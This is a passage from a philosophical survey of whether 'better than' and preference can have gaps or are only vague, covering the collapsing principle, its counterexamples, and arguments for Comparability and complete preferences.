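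Broome replied in 2009 that Carlson had assumed, without showing, that relevance can be vague in this way. Such vagueness is excluded by the collapsing principle, whose truth was the point in dispute. Elson calls this a strategy of intransigence. The strategy is consistent, but the same complaint applies to Broome, because his main reason for denying that relevance can be vague is the principle itself. Ordinary usage seems to favour Carlson. In Constantinescu's examples, it may be indeterminate whether generosity is a criterion for being "nice", or whether attending communal rituals is a criterion for being "religious".

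In his earlier paper, Constantinescu grants that concepts of this kind are common and restricts the principle. He distinguishes two sources of vagueness in a comparison. The comparison of Alf and Beth is vague because the criteria for being a good philosopher are unsettled, and he calls this derivative comparative vagueness. In genuine comparative vagueness, the criteria are settled, but the ranking of things that do well on different criteria is not. His amended principle covers only predicates with settled criteria.

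Carlson had anticipated such a restriction and thought it would be ad hoc and would make Broome's argument much less interesting, since so many comparisons involve features of doubtful relevance. Constantinescu answers that Broome always meant the principle for comparatives, and that the vagueness about Alf comes from a concept that is not comparative. Once we decide whether rhetoric counts, we can construct an ordinary standard configuration for "better philosopher", to which the principle applies.

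The distinction is less sharp than this answer suggests, because vagueness about whether a feature counts can be vagueness about its weight, with zero among the permitted weights. In the example of the two careers, pay and fulfilment definitely count, and it is vague how much. Suppose that prestige also matters, and that its weight could be anything from 0 to 0.1, including 0. Two careers with the same pay and fulfilment but different prestige would then compare just as Alf and Beth do. The more prestigious career would be better at every weight above zero and equally good at zero. Constantinescu would need to explain why a principle that applies to vague weights should stop applying when zero is one of them.

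### Much heavier than

Chang's counterexample uses the relation "much heavier than". Suppose we could reasonably set the minimum weight for being much heavier than a 5-kilogram box anywhere from 8 to 12 kilograms. A 10-kilogram box is then a borderline case. But the collapsing principle implies that it is definitely much heavier, because the 5-kilogram box is definitely not much heavier than it. The relation also has a hard zone, because neither a 5-kilogram box nor a 6-kilogram box is much heavier than the other. It resembles Broome's invented relation "mucheavier than", but has a vague threshold instead of one of exactly one kilogram.

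Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, replies that "much heavier than" is not a comparative in Broome's sense. Broome's comparatives are formed from a predicate F by adding "more" or "-er", and they hold when the first thing is F to a higher degree than the second. In "much heavier than", "much" modifies an already complete comparative. We can check this by adding another modifier, since "Smith is somewhat heavier than Jones" is good English but "Smith is somewhat much heavier than Jones" is not. Gustafsson adds that the restriction to true comparatives has other uses. "A little bit more F than" also compares two things, but it is clearly not transitive, and nobody takes this as evidence against the transitivity of "more F than".

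This is a good reply to Chang, and "better than" passes the same grammatical test. But passing the test shows only that Chang's relation is no evidence of gaps in "better than", not that "better than" has no gaps.

### Borderline features

Garcia and Werkmaster (2024) observe that critics of the principle have often used two kinds of borderline case. In the first, it is unclear whether a feature is relevant to the comparison, as with Alf's rhetoric. In the second, it is unclear whether the things being compared have the feature. Cases of the second kind avoid both Broome's 2009 reply and Constantinescu's restriction, because everyone can agree on which features are relevant.

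Gustafsson's example is the Balding Cavalier. Two prospective cavaliers are identical in every relevant respect, except that the first is definitely not bald and the second is borderline bald. Baldness definitely makes someone a worse cavalier. The second man is therefore definitely not the better cavalier, but since he is only borderline bald, it should be vague whether the first man is better.

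One might reply that the second man is at least balder than the first, and so definitely worse. Carlson (2013), in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle*, considers a "monadic" collapsing principle that would support this reply: if Y is definitely not F, and X is not definitely not F, then X is Fer than Y. Carlson then changes the example so that the second man is definitely bald, the first is borderline bald, and, given their other qualities, each is a good cavalier if and only if he is not bald. The second man is then definitely not good, and the first is not definitely not good, so the monadic principle makes the first definitely better. Yet the first man's only possible advantage is not being bald, and it is vague whether he has it.

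Andersson (2015), in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle*, defends the monadic principle with a similar pair of philosophers, one definitely narrow-minded and the other borderline. The principle implies that the borderline one is "more not narrow-minded", and Andersson concludes that the other is more narrow-minded, which is a relevant difference. Gustafsson objects that this argument assumes the principle it is meant to defend. He also denies that being "more not narrow-minded" is the same as being less narrow-minded, since the first expression requires that a negation can have degrees. Andersson concludes that the debate will reach a stalemate without a better argument for the collapsing principle.

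These examples depend on whether value varies with the degree of a feature or only with its presence. If each lost hair made a man a slightly worse cavalier, the man with less hair would be definitely worse, and the principle would hold. The counterexample works only if the judge cares solely about whether a cavalier is bald.

### Large countries

Elson's first counterexample calls one set "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A has ten tall men, set B has ten tall men and one man who is borderline tall, and set C has eleven tall men. A is definitely not settaller than B, and it is vague whether B is settaller than A. The collapsing principle then implies that B is definitely settaller than A, so the borderline man must be tall. The same reasoning about B and C implies that he is not tall. Elson concludes that if borderline cases exist, the principle leads to a contradiction.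 If they don't exist, the principle has nothing to apply to, and "better than" can't be vague either.

Gustafsson answers that "settaller than" is not a comparative, because there is no property of being settall that sets could have to different degrees. The "more" in "contains more tall men" means "a greater number of". Following a suggestion of Carlson's, he replaces the sets with countries and "settaller" with "more populous", which is a true comparative. One country has ten million inhabitants, and another has ten million plus one person who lives on its border. Gustafsson thinks a defender of the principle could still escape the contradiction by claiming that populousness comes in finer degrees than whole people. The second country could then be definitely more populous without definitely having more inhabitants.

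Elson's other counterexample uses "better as a holiday destination", which is clearly a comparative. Elson prefers large countries to countries that are not large, but doesn't care about size within either group. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not large, and France is borderline. The three are equally good in all other respects. Admissible cutoffs for "large" include France's own size and sizes slightly above and below it.

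| Where "large" begins | Countries that count as large | France and Ireland | China and France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below France's size | China, France | France better | Equally good |
| Just above France's size | China | Equally good | China better |

Ireland is better than France on neither line, so it is definitely false that Ireland is better. France is better than Ireland on one line, so it is not definitely false that France is better. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, from which Elson infers that France is definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large.

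Gustafsson objects to the inference from "better" to "large". Elson assumes that if two countries differ only in size and one is better, then the better one is large and the other is not. Gustafsson proposes a weaker assumption, which also allows a large country to be better than a borderline large one, and a borderline large one to be better than one that is not large. France could then be definitely better than Ireland while being only borderline large, and the principle would not produce a contradiction. If Elson stipulates the stronger assumption as part of the example, Gustafsson thinks we can question whether the example is plausible.

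According to Broome, Gustafsson has missed an argument from supervaluationism that supports the inference. Suppose France is only borderline large. Then on at least one sharpening, France is not large. On that sharpening, France and Ireland are equally good, because Elson is indifferent among countries that are not large. So France is not definitely better than Ireland, since that would require it to be better on every sharpening. It follows that if France is definitely better than Ireland, it is definitely large.

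This argument rules out Gustafsson's alternative for anyone who accepts supervaluationism. On any sharpening, a country is either large or not large, so there is no third class of borderline countries for Elson to rank between the other two. Gustafsson's proposal would work for a traveller with three levels of preference, or on a theory of vagueness that treats being borderline as an intermediate condition with its own value. But Elson has two levels of preference, and Broome's argument uses supervaluationism. The table is a counterexample even without the contradiction, because France is definitely not worse than Ireland, but is better on one sharpening and not better on another.

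Elson also considers whether Broome could restrict the principle to avoid such cases. Broome had pointed out to him that some similar examples don't lead to a contradiction. Suppose one navy has ten warships and another has ten warships and three borderline warships. If the principle makes the second navy definitely more warlike, that navy must have at least one extra warship, but on many theories of vagueness no particular ship need definitely be the extra one. Elson doubts that the principle would be much use if it were restricted to cases like this. Almost any borderline case of a predicate can be a member of a set, and we can compare that set with others by counting the members to which the predicate applies.

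### What Broome conceded

Broome accepts Elson's example as sound, and regards Carlson's and Gustafsson's as effective but less conclusive. He now claims only that the principle is intuitively attractive and "may well be true for common cases".

Broome thinks that Elson's example works only because it has an exceptional feature, which is that on every sharpening all the large countries are equally good, and all the rest are equally good. He calls the property in the example highly contrived and knows of no more natural property with this feature. But people often care about thresholds. An employer may want applicants who are fluent in French, and not care how fluent they are beyond that. Since "fluent" is vague, this employer's ranking of applicants would have the same structure as Elson's ranking of countries. So the feature doesn't seem unusual for particular kinds of goodness, though it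 may be for goodness as a whole.

More helpfully for Broome, the example contains no hard gap. Any country larger than France is either borderline better than France or equally good, and any smaller country is either borderline worse or equally good. Countries of exactly France's size are definitely equally good. So France is not in a gap with any country, even though the two borderlines do not overlap. Rabinowicz, who found Carlson's counterexamples convincing, noticed the same limitation in them. It is vague whether Alf is better than Beth or equally good, but he is definitely one or the other.

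### The weaker principle

Carlson (2013) and Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, discuss a weaker version that allows for this:

If Y is definitely not Fer than X, and X is not definitely not Fer than Y, then X is definitely either Fer than Y or equally F.

This version gives acceptable results in the earlier cases. Alf is definitely at least as good a philosopher as Beth, the cavalier with hair is definitely at least as good as the borderline one, and France is definitely at least as good a destination as Ireland.

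The weaker version still excludes a hard zone with vague borders. In the non-overlapping pattern for the law careers, for example, law is definitely neither better nor worse than the clarinet career, C, at pay between 7.27 and 8.89, and is borderline better between 8.89 and 10. Let X be law at pay 9.5.

1. C is definitely not better than X, and X is not definitely not better than C.
2. By the weaker principle, X is better than C or equally good on every sharpening.
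3. X is only borderline better than C, so on at least one sharpening it is not better. On that sharpening, X and C are equally good.
4. Law at pay 8 is definitely worse than X, because it differs only in having lower pay. On the sharpening where X and C are equally good, law at pay 8 is therefore worse than C.
5. But law at pay 8 is in the hard zone, so C is not better than it on any sharpening. This is a contradiction.

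The same reasoning rules out overlapping vagueness. In that pattern, C is definitely not better than law at pay 9. But if law at 9.5 were equal to C on some sharpening, law at 9 would be worse than C on that sharpening, which is a contradiction. Elson's countries avoid the contradiction at step 4, because on a sharpening where France and Ireland are equally good, a country of intermediate size is equally good too, so it doesn't follow that it is worse.

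The weaker principle would serve Broome's purposes as well as the original, and it survives the counterexamples that refuted the original. But Broome sees no "independent attraction" in it, and agrees with Carlson that without the original principle there are no grounds for holding on to the weaker one. He reports that Herlitz and Andersson disagree, but thinks their argument is mistaken.

Broome's position here is consistent with his original appeal to the slightest advantage. That appeal does not support a principle that allows the thing with the advantage to be exactly equal to the other.

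The weaker principle also follows if every sharpening of "better than" is complete, but this doesn't help Broome. If Y is better than X on no sharpening, completeness makes X at least as good as Y on every sharpening, as the principle requires. Anyone who already thinks that the sharpenings have no gaps should therefore accept it. But someone who believes in gaps will say that law at pay 9.5 is either better than C or in a gap with it, and that it is vague which. The weaker principle rules this out, and it is unclear what could persuade such a person to accept it.

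### Gaps with vague borders in a model

Rabinowicz describes how a gap with vague borders could arise. He analyses value in terms of fitting preferences. One thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two things are equally good if we are required to be indifferent between them. Sometimes we are permitted to prefer either of two things, in which case neither is better and they are not equally good. Rabinowicz uses this to define parity, the relation that Chang proposed.

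The model contains a class of permissible preference orderings, and one thing is better than another if it ranks higher in every ordering in the class. Rabinowicz lets it be vague which orderings belong to the class, and each sharpening specifies one exact class.

His example comes from population ethics. Many people think that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse if that person's well-being is within a certain neutral range. Call the world without the addition Original. Lower is the same world with a person added at a level well inside the neutral range, and Higher is the world with that person added at a level on the range's vague upper boundary. Higher is definitely better than Lower, because the added person is better off in it and everyone else is equally well off. Rabinowicz considers five orderings, all of which rank Higher above Lower:

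| Ordering | From most to least preferred |
|---|---|
| P1 | Higher, Original, Lower |
| P2 | Higher, Lower, Original |
| P3 | Higher, then Original and Lower together |
| P4 | Higher and Original together, then Lower |
| P5 | Original, Higher, Lower |

On one sharpening, only P1, P2 and P3 are permissible. All three rank Higher above Original, so Higher is better. On the other, all five are permissible. P1 and P5 rank Higher and Original in opposite orders, so the two are in a gap, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. It is therefore vague whether Higher is better than Original or in a gap with it. But both sharpenings include P1 and P2, which rank Original and Lower in opposite orders, so Original and Lower are definitely in a gap.

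Original is definitely not better than Higher, and it is vague whether Higher is better than Original, so the example violates the collapsing principle. It also violates the weaker principle, because on the second sharpening Higher is neither better than Original nor equally good. The non-overlapping pattern for the law careers has the same structure if we treat each band as the set of permissible weights for pay.

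The model shows that a hard zone can have vague borders without violating the asymmetry or transitivity of "better than", even if supervaluationism is true. Broome would need another reason to exclude such a zone. He could reject the analysis of betterness in terms of permissible preference, and Rabinowicz admits one difficulty with it. The transitivity of "better than" seems to be a conceptual truth, but in the model it follows only from a requirement that permissible preferences be transitive. Rabinowicz is not sure how to answer someone who finds this unsatisfactory. The example also assumes from the start that additions in the neutral range create gaps, so it shows only that a hard zone with vague borders is coherent, not that one ever occurs.

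Rabinowicz also points out that even if the collapsing principle were true, Broome's argument would exclude only *definite* gaps. It could still be vague whether two things were in a gap. Broome admits he can't exclude this mixed case on logical grounds.

### The argument from gradation

Because the collapsing principle is in doubt, Broome now relies more on his second formal argument. It starts from the intuition that things higher in the chain compare more favourably with the standard. Greatervaluation explains this wherever the comparison is vague, because a higher thing is better than the standard on every sharpening on which a lower thing is, and on some others.

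In the non-overlapping pattern, for example, it is vague how far the band of weights extends on each side of 0.5. Law at pay 9.5 is better than C if the band extends less than about 0.079 on each side. Law at pay 9.2 is better only if the band extends less than about 0.065. Law at 9.5 is therefore better than C on every sharpening on which law at 9.2 is, and on some others too. So law is more clearly better than C at 9.5 than at 9.2, as we would expect. The same reasoning shows that, on the lower border, C becomes more clearly better than law as pay in law falls.

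Pay keeps rising throughout, but the gradation stops at one border of the hard zone and starts again at the other. Broome counts this interruption as evidence against hard zones.

Broome admits that the evidence is inconclusive, because degrees can also come from sources other than vagueness, and these can even override the ordering that greatervaluation would give. But he thinks a defender of gaps would need "more assumptions and more theoretical apparatus" to show that a hard zone has such degrees.

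Rabinowicz's model already seems to have what is needed to answer the argument from gradation. Suppose that, throughout the hard zone, people may definitely give pay any weight between 0.45 and 0.55. Law at pay 7.5 beats C on weights above 0.533, and law at pay 8.5 beats it on weights above 0.471. The higher-paid law job therefore beats C on every permissible weight on which the lower-paid one does, and on some others. This is the same relation that greatervaluation uses, with permissible weights in place of sharpenings. A defender of gaps can say that law at 8.5 compares more favourably with C because more of the permissible preferences support it. The argument from gradation is therefore a problem mainly for people who think a gap is just the absence of a comparison, with no permissible rankings behind it.

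### What the formal arguments can still support

The counterexamples in which one thing is definitely at least as good as another are not standard configurations, because Broome's chains require each thing to be definitely better than everything below it. Elson's countries don't form such a chain, since any two definitely large countries are equally good. Alf and Beth don't form one either. In the careers example, higher pay always makes law better, so Broome could still hope that the principle is true there.

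The collapsing principle is true in this case if the sharpenings are complete. Each complete sharpening has one level of pay below which law is worse than C and above which it is better. If that level varies between sharpenings, C is better on some sharpenings and law is better on others throughout the zone, so the vagueness is symmetrical, as the principle requires. Exceptions could occur only at the two ends of the zone, and the careers example has none even there, because the permitted weights are strictly between 0.4 and 0.6.

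So in a standard configuration, the principle can fail over a whole stretch of the chain only if some sharpenings have gaps. Anyone who thinks the principle holds for careers therefore needs a reason to think that no sharpening has gaps that would violate it. Broome's original reason was that the slightest advantage makes one thing better than another, but he has accepted a case where that is false. Belief in gaps remains consistent despite the formal arguments, and Broome now gives more weight to how well vagueness explains the way we ought to choose.

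## From betterness to preference: does the agent have a complete ranking?

Broome's argument concerns comparatives, such as "better than". "Prefers" is not the comparative form of any adjective, so even if he is right that any two careers are comparable in goodness, it doesn't follow that anyone has complete preferences. To draw that conclusion, we need a premise linking "prefers" to some expression that obeys the logic of comparison.

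One natural way of linking betterness to preference gives the opposite result. Suppose that preferring law to the clarinet is the same as judging law to be the better career. If it is vague which career is better, a person who recognises this may not judge either career better or judge them equally good. That person definitely has no preference and is definitely not indifferent, so vagueness in "better than" would produce a gap in preference.

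Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl instead appeal to liking to argue that everyone's preferences are complete. They combine a principle about all comparatives with a claim that connects preference with a comparative form of liking.

### The case for Comparability

Comparability is the principle that if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The condition excludes things that don't have the property to any degree. For example, the square root of two has no height, so it is not at least as tall as itself, and the principle doesn't require it to be comparable in height to the Eiffel Tower.

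Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject the collapsing principle and argue instead from inferences that ordinary speakers treat as valid. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" we infer that Kyle's is better, and from "Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's" we infer that Kyle's is at least as good. These inferences seem just as compelling with an invented adjective in place of "good". But if neither paper were at least as good as the other, both premises would be true and both conclusions false. Comparability explains why the inferences seem valid.

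An opponent could say that speakers who compare two papers take it for granted that the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with conditionals. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" takes it for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari. Suppose Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but less accurate. "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" still seems fine, and nobody would object that the speaker has assumed comparability. Nor do we generally hear "x does not stand in this relation to y" as implying that y stands in it to x. For example, nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburettor because my carburettor is not part of your computer.

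Their second set of arguments uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if x is F and y is not F, then x is more F than y. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. Suppose a law career is in a gap with each of two clarinet careers whose salaries differ by only $10. We would expect there to be such a law career whatever the clarinet salaries are. We could then move from a terrible career to an excellent one in many steps, each between two careers in a gap. At some step we would pass from a career that isn't good to one that is. Strong Monotonicity implies that the second is better, so the two cannot be in a gap.

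A believer in gaps could reply that no gap crosses the line between good careers and the rest. Dorr and colleagues find this arbitrary, since careers near that line involve the same trade-offs as careers elsewhere. The believer would also have to give the same reply for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", which would leave little room for gaps.

The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. In the careers example, suppose that a career counts as good when its utility is at least 6 on every permitted weight, and as better than another when its utility is higher on every permitted weight. Law at pay 9 has utility 4 + 5w, which is at least 6 for every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is good. The clarinet career, C, has utility 8 − 4w, which is below 6 when w is above 0.5, so it is not good. Yet law at pay 9 is not better than C, because C has the higher utility when w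 is below 0.444. A believer in gaps must therefore accept that a good career may fail to be better than one that isn't good.

Someone who holds this view can still say that a career that isn't good is never at least as good as one that is, because anything at least as good as a good thing is itself good. But this principle doesn't explain why the stronger inference, that the good career is better, seems so obvious. If each weight is instead a sharpening, we can keep the stronger inference, since on any single weight a number that is at least 6 is greater than a number below 6.

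*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of gaps in value. The inference from "not as good" to "worse" does not depend on Strong Monotonicity, so a believer in gaps needs to answer it too.

Dorr and colleagues also object to Rabinowicz's analysis of value in terms of required preferences, which provided a coherent model of gaps. On his analysis, x is at least as good as y if we are required either to prefer x or to be indifferent. Suppose exactly these two attitudes are permitted. Then x is at least as good as y, and y is not at least as good as x. But x is not better, because we are not required to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result, but Dorr and colleagues reject it because they take "better" to mean "at least as good, and not the other way round".

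Broome could not show that every sharpening of "better than" is complete, but this follows if Comparability is part of the logic of comparatives. A sharpening has to respect the logic of the word it sharpens, which is also why no sharpening makes "better than" intransitive. It can still be vague which of two careers is better, and Dorr and colleagues accept that it often is. They assume only that "either it is so or it is not" remains true of vague matters, as it does on supervaluationism.

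### The bridge through liking

In their paper on preference, Dorr and colleagues make two claims about how it relates to liking. A person prefers x to y if and only if they like x more than y, and is indifferent between them if and only if they like the two equally. The argument then runs as follows for the person choosing between law and the clarinet.

1. The person has some preferences about each career. For example, they prefer each to the same career with lower pay.
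2. So they like each career at least as much as something else, and therefore at least as much as itself.
3. By Comparability for the verb "like", they like law at least as much as the clarinet, or the clarinet at least as much as law.
4. So they like one career more than the other, or like the two equally.
5. By the bridge, they prefer one career to the other or are indifferent.

The argument does not require the person to be rational, so if it is sound, nobody has ever had a preferential gap between two things about which they had any preferences.

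The claim about preference and the logic of comparatives are enough, without the claim about indifference, to show that if someone does not prefer x to y, and does not prefer y to z, they do not prefer x to z. In the small-improvement argument, the agent supposedly does not prefer the improved law career, L+, to C, and does not prefer C to the original law career, L. It would follow that the agent does not prefer L+ to L, but the agent does.

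The evidence for this link between betterness and preference is again mostly linguistic. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. It is also hard to see what indifference between two restaurants could require beyond liking them equally. In many languages, the natural translation of "I prefer tea to coffee" contains an explicit comparative. The Irish is literally "is better with me tea than coffee", and Finnish speakers say that they like tea more than coffee. Dorr and colleagues give similar examples from Mandarin and Hindi. Some of these languages also have a separate verb for preferring, but Irish seems to have none, and the Finnish one is a recent import. Dorr and colleagues argue that it would be strange if speakers of these languages could not easily talk about something so basic to human psychology.

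One could object that liking is too narrow, since a person may like smoking more than not smoking and still prefer, all things considered, to stop. Dorr and colleagues answer that "like" can cover motives other than pleasure, and that "want more" or "desire more strongly" would serve as well. They need only some comparative that matches preference in every case.

The bridge also implies that nobody can have intransitive preferences, since it equates preferring with liking more, and liking more is transitive. Yet most decision theorists think that people often have such preferences, and that transitivity is a standard people sometimes fail to meet. The philosopher Michael Resnik, for example, thought that experiments could easily show such failures. Dorr and colleagues use this conflict to argue that anyone who finds complete preferences incredible should reject the bridge rather than Comparability.

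This is good advice, and it shows that the bridge would turn completeness and transitivity from standards for rational agents into facts about anyone who has preferences. Nobody could violate them, so there would be no need to argue that we ought to obey them. People who say they prefer x to y, y to z and z to x would be wrong about at least one of their preferences. That is possible, but it is a lot to infer from how we use the word "prefer".

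### Preference as a disposition to choose

Dorr and colleagues attribute to the statistician Leonard Savage a behavioural account of preference, on which a person prefers x to y if and only if they are disposed to choose x when offered the two. This account allows gaps in a person's ranking. Someone may be disposed to choose L+ over L, but have no disposition either way between L+ and C, or between L and C. If indifference between two options requires preferring the same things to each, this person is not indifferent between L and C, because they prefer L+ to L but not to C, and so their ranking has a gap.

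Dorr and colleagues doubt that any ordinary meaning of "prefers" is tied so closely to behaviour. Philosophers of mind gave up defining mental states by behaviour around 1960, and few now accept more than a looser connection that holds in normal cases. Dorr and colleagues also argue that the behavioural account can be used to argue against gaps in an agent's preferences. "Disposed" is a gradable adjective, since we can be more or less disposed to do something. If we say that a person prefers x to y when they are *more* disposed to choose x than y, then Comparability applies to "disposed", and the person's preferences rank every pair of options.

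This repair secures completeness only one pair at a time, because what an agent is more disposed to choose from one pair doesn't logically constrain what it is more disposed to choose from another. Suppose an agent always takes L+ over L, takes L over C in 52 cases out of 100, and takes C over L+ in 51 out of 100. If we measure dispositions by these frequencies, the agent prefers L+ to L, L to C, and C to L+. Its preferences are complete but form a cycle, which is impossible if preferring is liking more. The repair also counts any slight bias in how someone picks as a preference. A person who tends to take the option on the left would count as preferring law when it is on the left and the clarinet when the two are swapped.

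So the comparative account does little to help someone who also accepts the bridge through liking. But the original account doesn't clearly support gaps either. If "disposed" is vague, it may be vague whether a weak tendency to choose law counts as a disposition, and so whether there is a gap.

### Preference as judgement

Broome, among others, has taken preferring one option to another to be judging it better. This view allows gaps in a person's preferences even if Comparability is true. Someone who accepts Comparability and thinks L+ is better than L should conclude that either L+ is better than C or C is better than L. But they can judge that one or the other is true without judging which. Dorr and colleagues note that Broome, despite his view of betterness, seemed willing in 1991 to deny that rational people must have complete preferences.

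They have two replies. First, it makes perfect sense to say "I prefer vanilla to chocolate, although I'm not sure it's better." Second, people who suspend judgement about which option is better usually have some degree of confidence about it, and this can give them a preference. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that law is better by 10 units and that the clarinet is better by 1. This person does not judge that law is better, but its expected advantage of 4.5 units is an obvious reason to prefer it.

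These replies show that someone can have a preference without the matching judgement, but not that everyone who suspends judgement has a preference. A believer in gaps can say that the person choosing a career has no exact degree of confidence either. Dorr and colleagues apply Comparability to the adjective "confident" too. We can compare the person's confidence that law is better with their confidence that a ball drawn from an urn will be red, for every possible proportion of red balls. If every such comparison has an answer, the answers together determine a single number. So this reply is only as strong as the case for Comparability.

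The accounts differ over what a preference is. If preferring law is just liking it more, the preference depends only on how much the person likes each career, and there is no further comparative attitude that could be missing. If a preference is instead an attitude to a pair of options, like a comparative judgement, the person may not have formed it. Similarly, someone may have no opinion on whether the number of stars is even, although it is either even or odd.

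### Unknown, unsettled or absent

Dorr and colleagues suggest that complete preferences seem absurd only if we assume that our preferences are luminous, the philosopher Timothy Williamson's word for conditions that we are always in a position to know we are in. If preferences were luminous, someone who found neither a preference nor indifference in themselves would have neither. But Williamson has argued that hardly any conditions are luminous, and we often find it hard to know which of two cuisines we would prefer for dinner.

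Vagueness is another possible explanation for why people report neither a preference nor indifference. We can say without contradiction that a man with thinning hair "isn't bald, but he isn't not bald either", meaning that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Dorr and colleagues propose that "neither is better, and they're not equally good" usually means that neither option is definitely better, and they're not definitely equally good. They point out that philosophers who defend gaps in the ranking rarely state their examples without qualification. Derek Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about which of two very different pains is worse, and Sen that we may not be able to decide which of two distributions is more unequal. Critics of transitivity, in contrast, say outright that one thing is worse than another.

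Espinoza had already used vagueness against the small-improvement argument, and Gustafsson has defended a similar diagnosis. Applied to preference, the objection is that the argument's two denials cannot both be true on any one sharpening. The careers show this, with each weight as a sharpening of "prefers":

| Weight on pay (w) | "The agent prefers neither L nor C" | "The agent does not prefer L+ to C" |
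|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (8/17) or below | False | True |
| Between 8/17 and 0.5 | False | False |
| Exactly 0.5 | True | False |
| Above 0.5 | False | False |

Each denial is true on some weight, so neither is definitely false. But no weight makes both true, so their conjunction is definitely false. If we weaken "not" to "not definitely" in each, both become true, but they then show only that the agent is not definitely indifferent and does not definitely prefer either career. Such an agent may still have a complete ranking.

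The agent prefers clarinet when law pays 5 and law when it pays 11, and a series of small rises leads from one salary to the other. On either view, one of those rises must take the agent from not preferring law to preferring it. The second denial also gets some of its appeal from the thought that a small rise could never do this. Since that thought is false on either view, it gives no support to gaps.

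The objection shows that the small-improvement argument fails to establish a gap, but it does not rule one out. A person with a real gap would find the two denials just as natural, and would be right to make them without adding "definitely". Dorr and colleagues also offer two explanations that differ unless epistemicism about vagueness is correct. If the preference is unknown, the person has failed to discover a fact. If "prefers" is vague and supervaluationism is correct, nothing settles which career the person prefers, so more introspection will not help.

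### Elson's burden-shifting argument

Elson argues for the vagueness view without relying on the collapsing principle or any claim about the logic of all comparatives. Nearly everyone accepts that some evaluative words are vague. If vagueness alone would produce hard comparisons like the ones we find, anyone who also believes in gaps should explain why we need them.

Elson describes two ways in which comparisons become vague. The rate of exchange between different respects can be vague, as with pay and fulfilment, or a category can be vague. Suppose a country's military strength depends only on its number of military-aged men, and 57-year-olds are borderline. If one country has 20,000 more men aged 57 and the other has 10,000 more men aged 50, it is vague which is stronger, even though only one quantity matters.

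An opponent might deny that evaluative words are vague in this way. Elson replies that value depends on ordinary facts that are vague. A rich person who gives £5 a month to charity is stingy, but a poor person who gives the same amount is not. If a merchant who also gives £5 a month is borderline rich, and everything else is equal, it must be vague whether she is stingy. Otherwise the connection between wealth and stinginess would not be definite.

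Vagueness also explains why hard comparisons are common when each option is better in some respect. Comparing such options requires a rate of exchange, and that rate is seldom exact. The comparison isn't hard, though, if one option is better at every admissible rate, as law is at pay 11. Exact equality is rare because every admissible rate would have to make the options equal.

Elson looks for cases that would need a different explanation. Suppose we know only the order in which athletes finished in several events, and have no way to tell how much each place is worth. If one athlete did better in the first event and another in the second, neither would be better overall, but not because of a vague rate of exchange. Elson accepts that such a system is coherent but doubts that we use one. Sports officials award points for each place, and we think the difference between first and second matters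 more than the difference between 31st and 32nd.

Elson acknowledges that the argument has limits. It shows only that believing in both gaps and vagueness is unparsimonious, not that the two cannot occur together. It also counts some unusual cases as hard comparisons, such as that of Alf and Beth, where it is vague whether Alf is the better philosopher but definite that Beth is not.

The burden of proof is harder to shift for preference. A gap in betterness looks like an additional and puzzling feature of value, whereas a gap in preference may just be a missing attitude, which is as familiar as vagueness. Elson allows that indeterminate preferences might even explain vagueness in betterness, instead of the reverse. In the main example, Katie must choose between seeing polar bears in Manitoba and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida, and it may be vague which is better for her *because* her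 preferences are indeterminate. But this suggestion assumes that her preferences are indeterminate and gives no independent reason to think they are not incomplete instead.

### Parity and the case against vagueness

Chang denies both that hard cases are vague and that the options in them are incomparable. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argued that no two bearers of value are incomparable and that there are more ways of comparing things than we usually suppose. One of these is her fourth relation, parity. Her disagreement with others who believe in gaps is partly about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* follows Chang in calling two things incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them, and parity is a positive relation. But if two careers are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other,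 so a corresponding relation among preferences would still violate completeness.

Elson takes up Chang's argument that a coin toss may settle a borderline case but not a hard one. Chang illustrates it with a sorting game played by Jack and Jill, who may put a borderline bald man in different piles without really disagreeing. But if they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, Chang thinks their dispute is substantive.

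Elson replies that they cannot have such a dispute if they are fully informed and agree that the case is hard. If Jack still had reasons of creativity for choosing Mozart, those reasons would make Mozart more creative, and the case would not be hard. Elson also thinks Constantinescu's appeal to what is at stake can't be the whole explanation, because nothing is at stake in the game.

To make a fairer comparison, Elson imagines two admissions officers with one place left and two applicants, one with test scores about 5 per cent higher and the other with somewhat more volunteering. In one version, the officers must admit the better candidate, which is a hard evaluative choice. In the other, they must favour the applicant with higher scores unless that applicant has "substantially fewer" volunteering hours. The higher scorer is a borderline case of this, so the second choice is plainly vague.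 Elson sees no difference in how the officers may proceed, because their instructions don't settle either case and they can only choose arbitrarily.

The comparison weakens Chang's argument, but she could reply that officers who must admit the better candidate should go on thinking about what makes a candidate good, while the other officers have nothing more to think about. Dorr and colleagues give an answer that doesn't depend on how people should act. They consider a long series that alternates between law and clarinet careers and gradually improves, in which each career seems neither better nor worse than the next. People who judge the series this way will also tend to deny, for each pair of neighbours, that one is a good career and the other isn't. But if all those denials were true, either every career in the series would be good or none would. People tend to make such denials when a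 word is vague, and the denials about "good" feel no different from the denials about "better".

With preference, there is another reason why settling a hard case may not feel like stipulation. Someone who decides after months of thought that pay matters more has changed what they care about, not just chosen a sharper meaning for "prefers". They now prefer law, when before they did not definitely prefer it. This change can be important, and others can argue with them about it, whether they started with a gap or with an indeterminate ranking, so we can't tell which it was from the seriousness of the decision.

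### What people's reports could show

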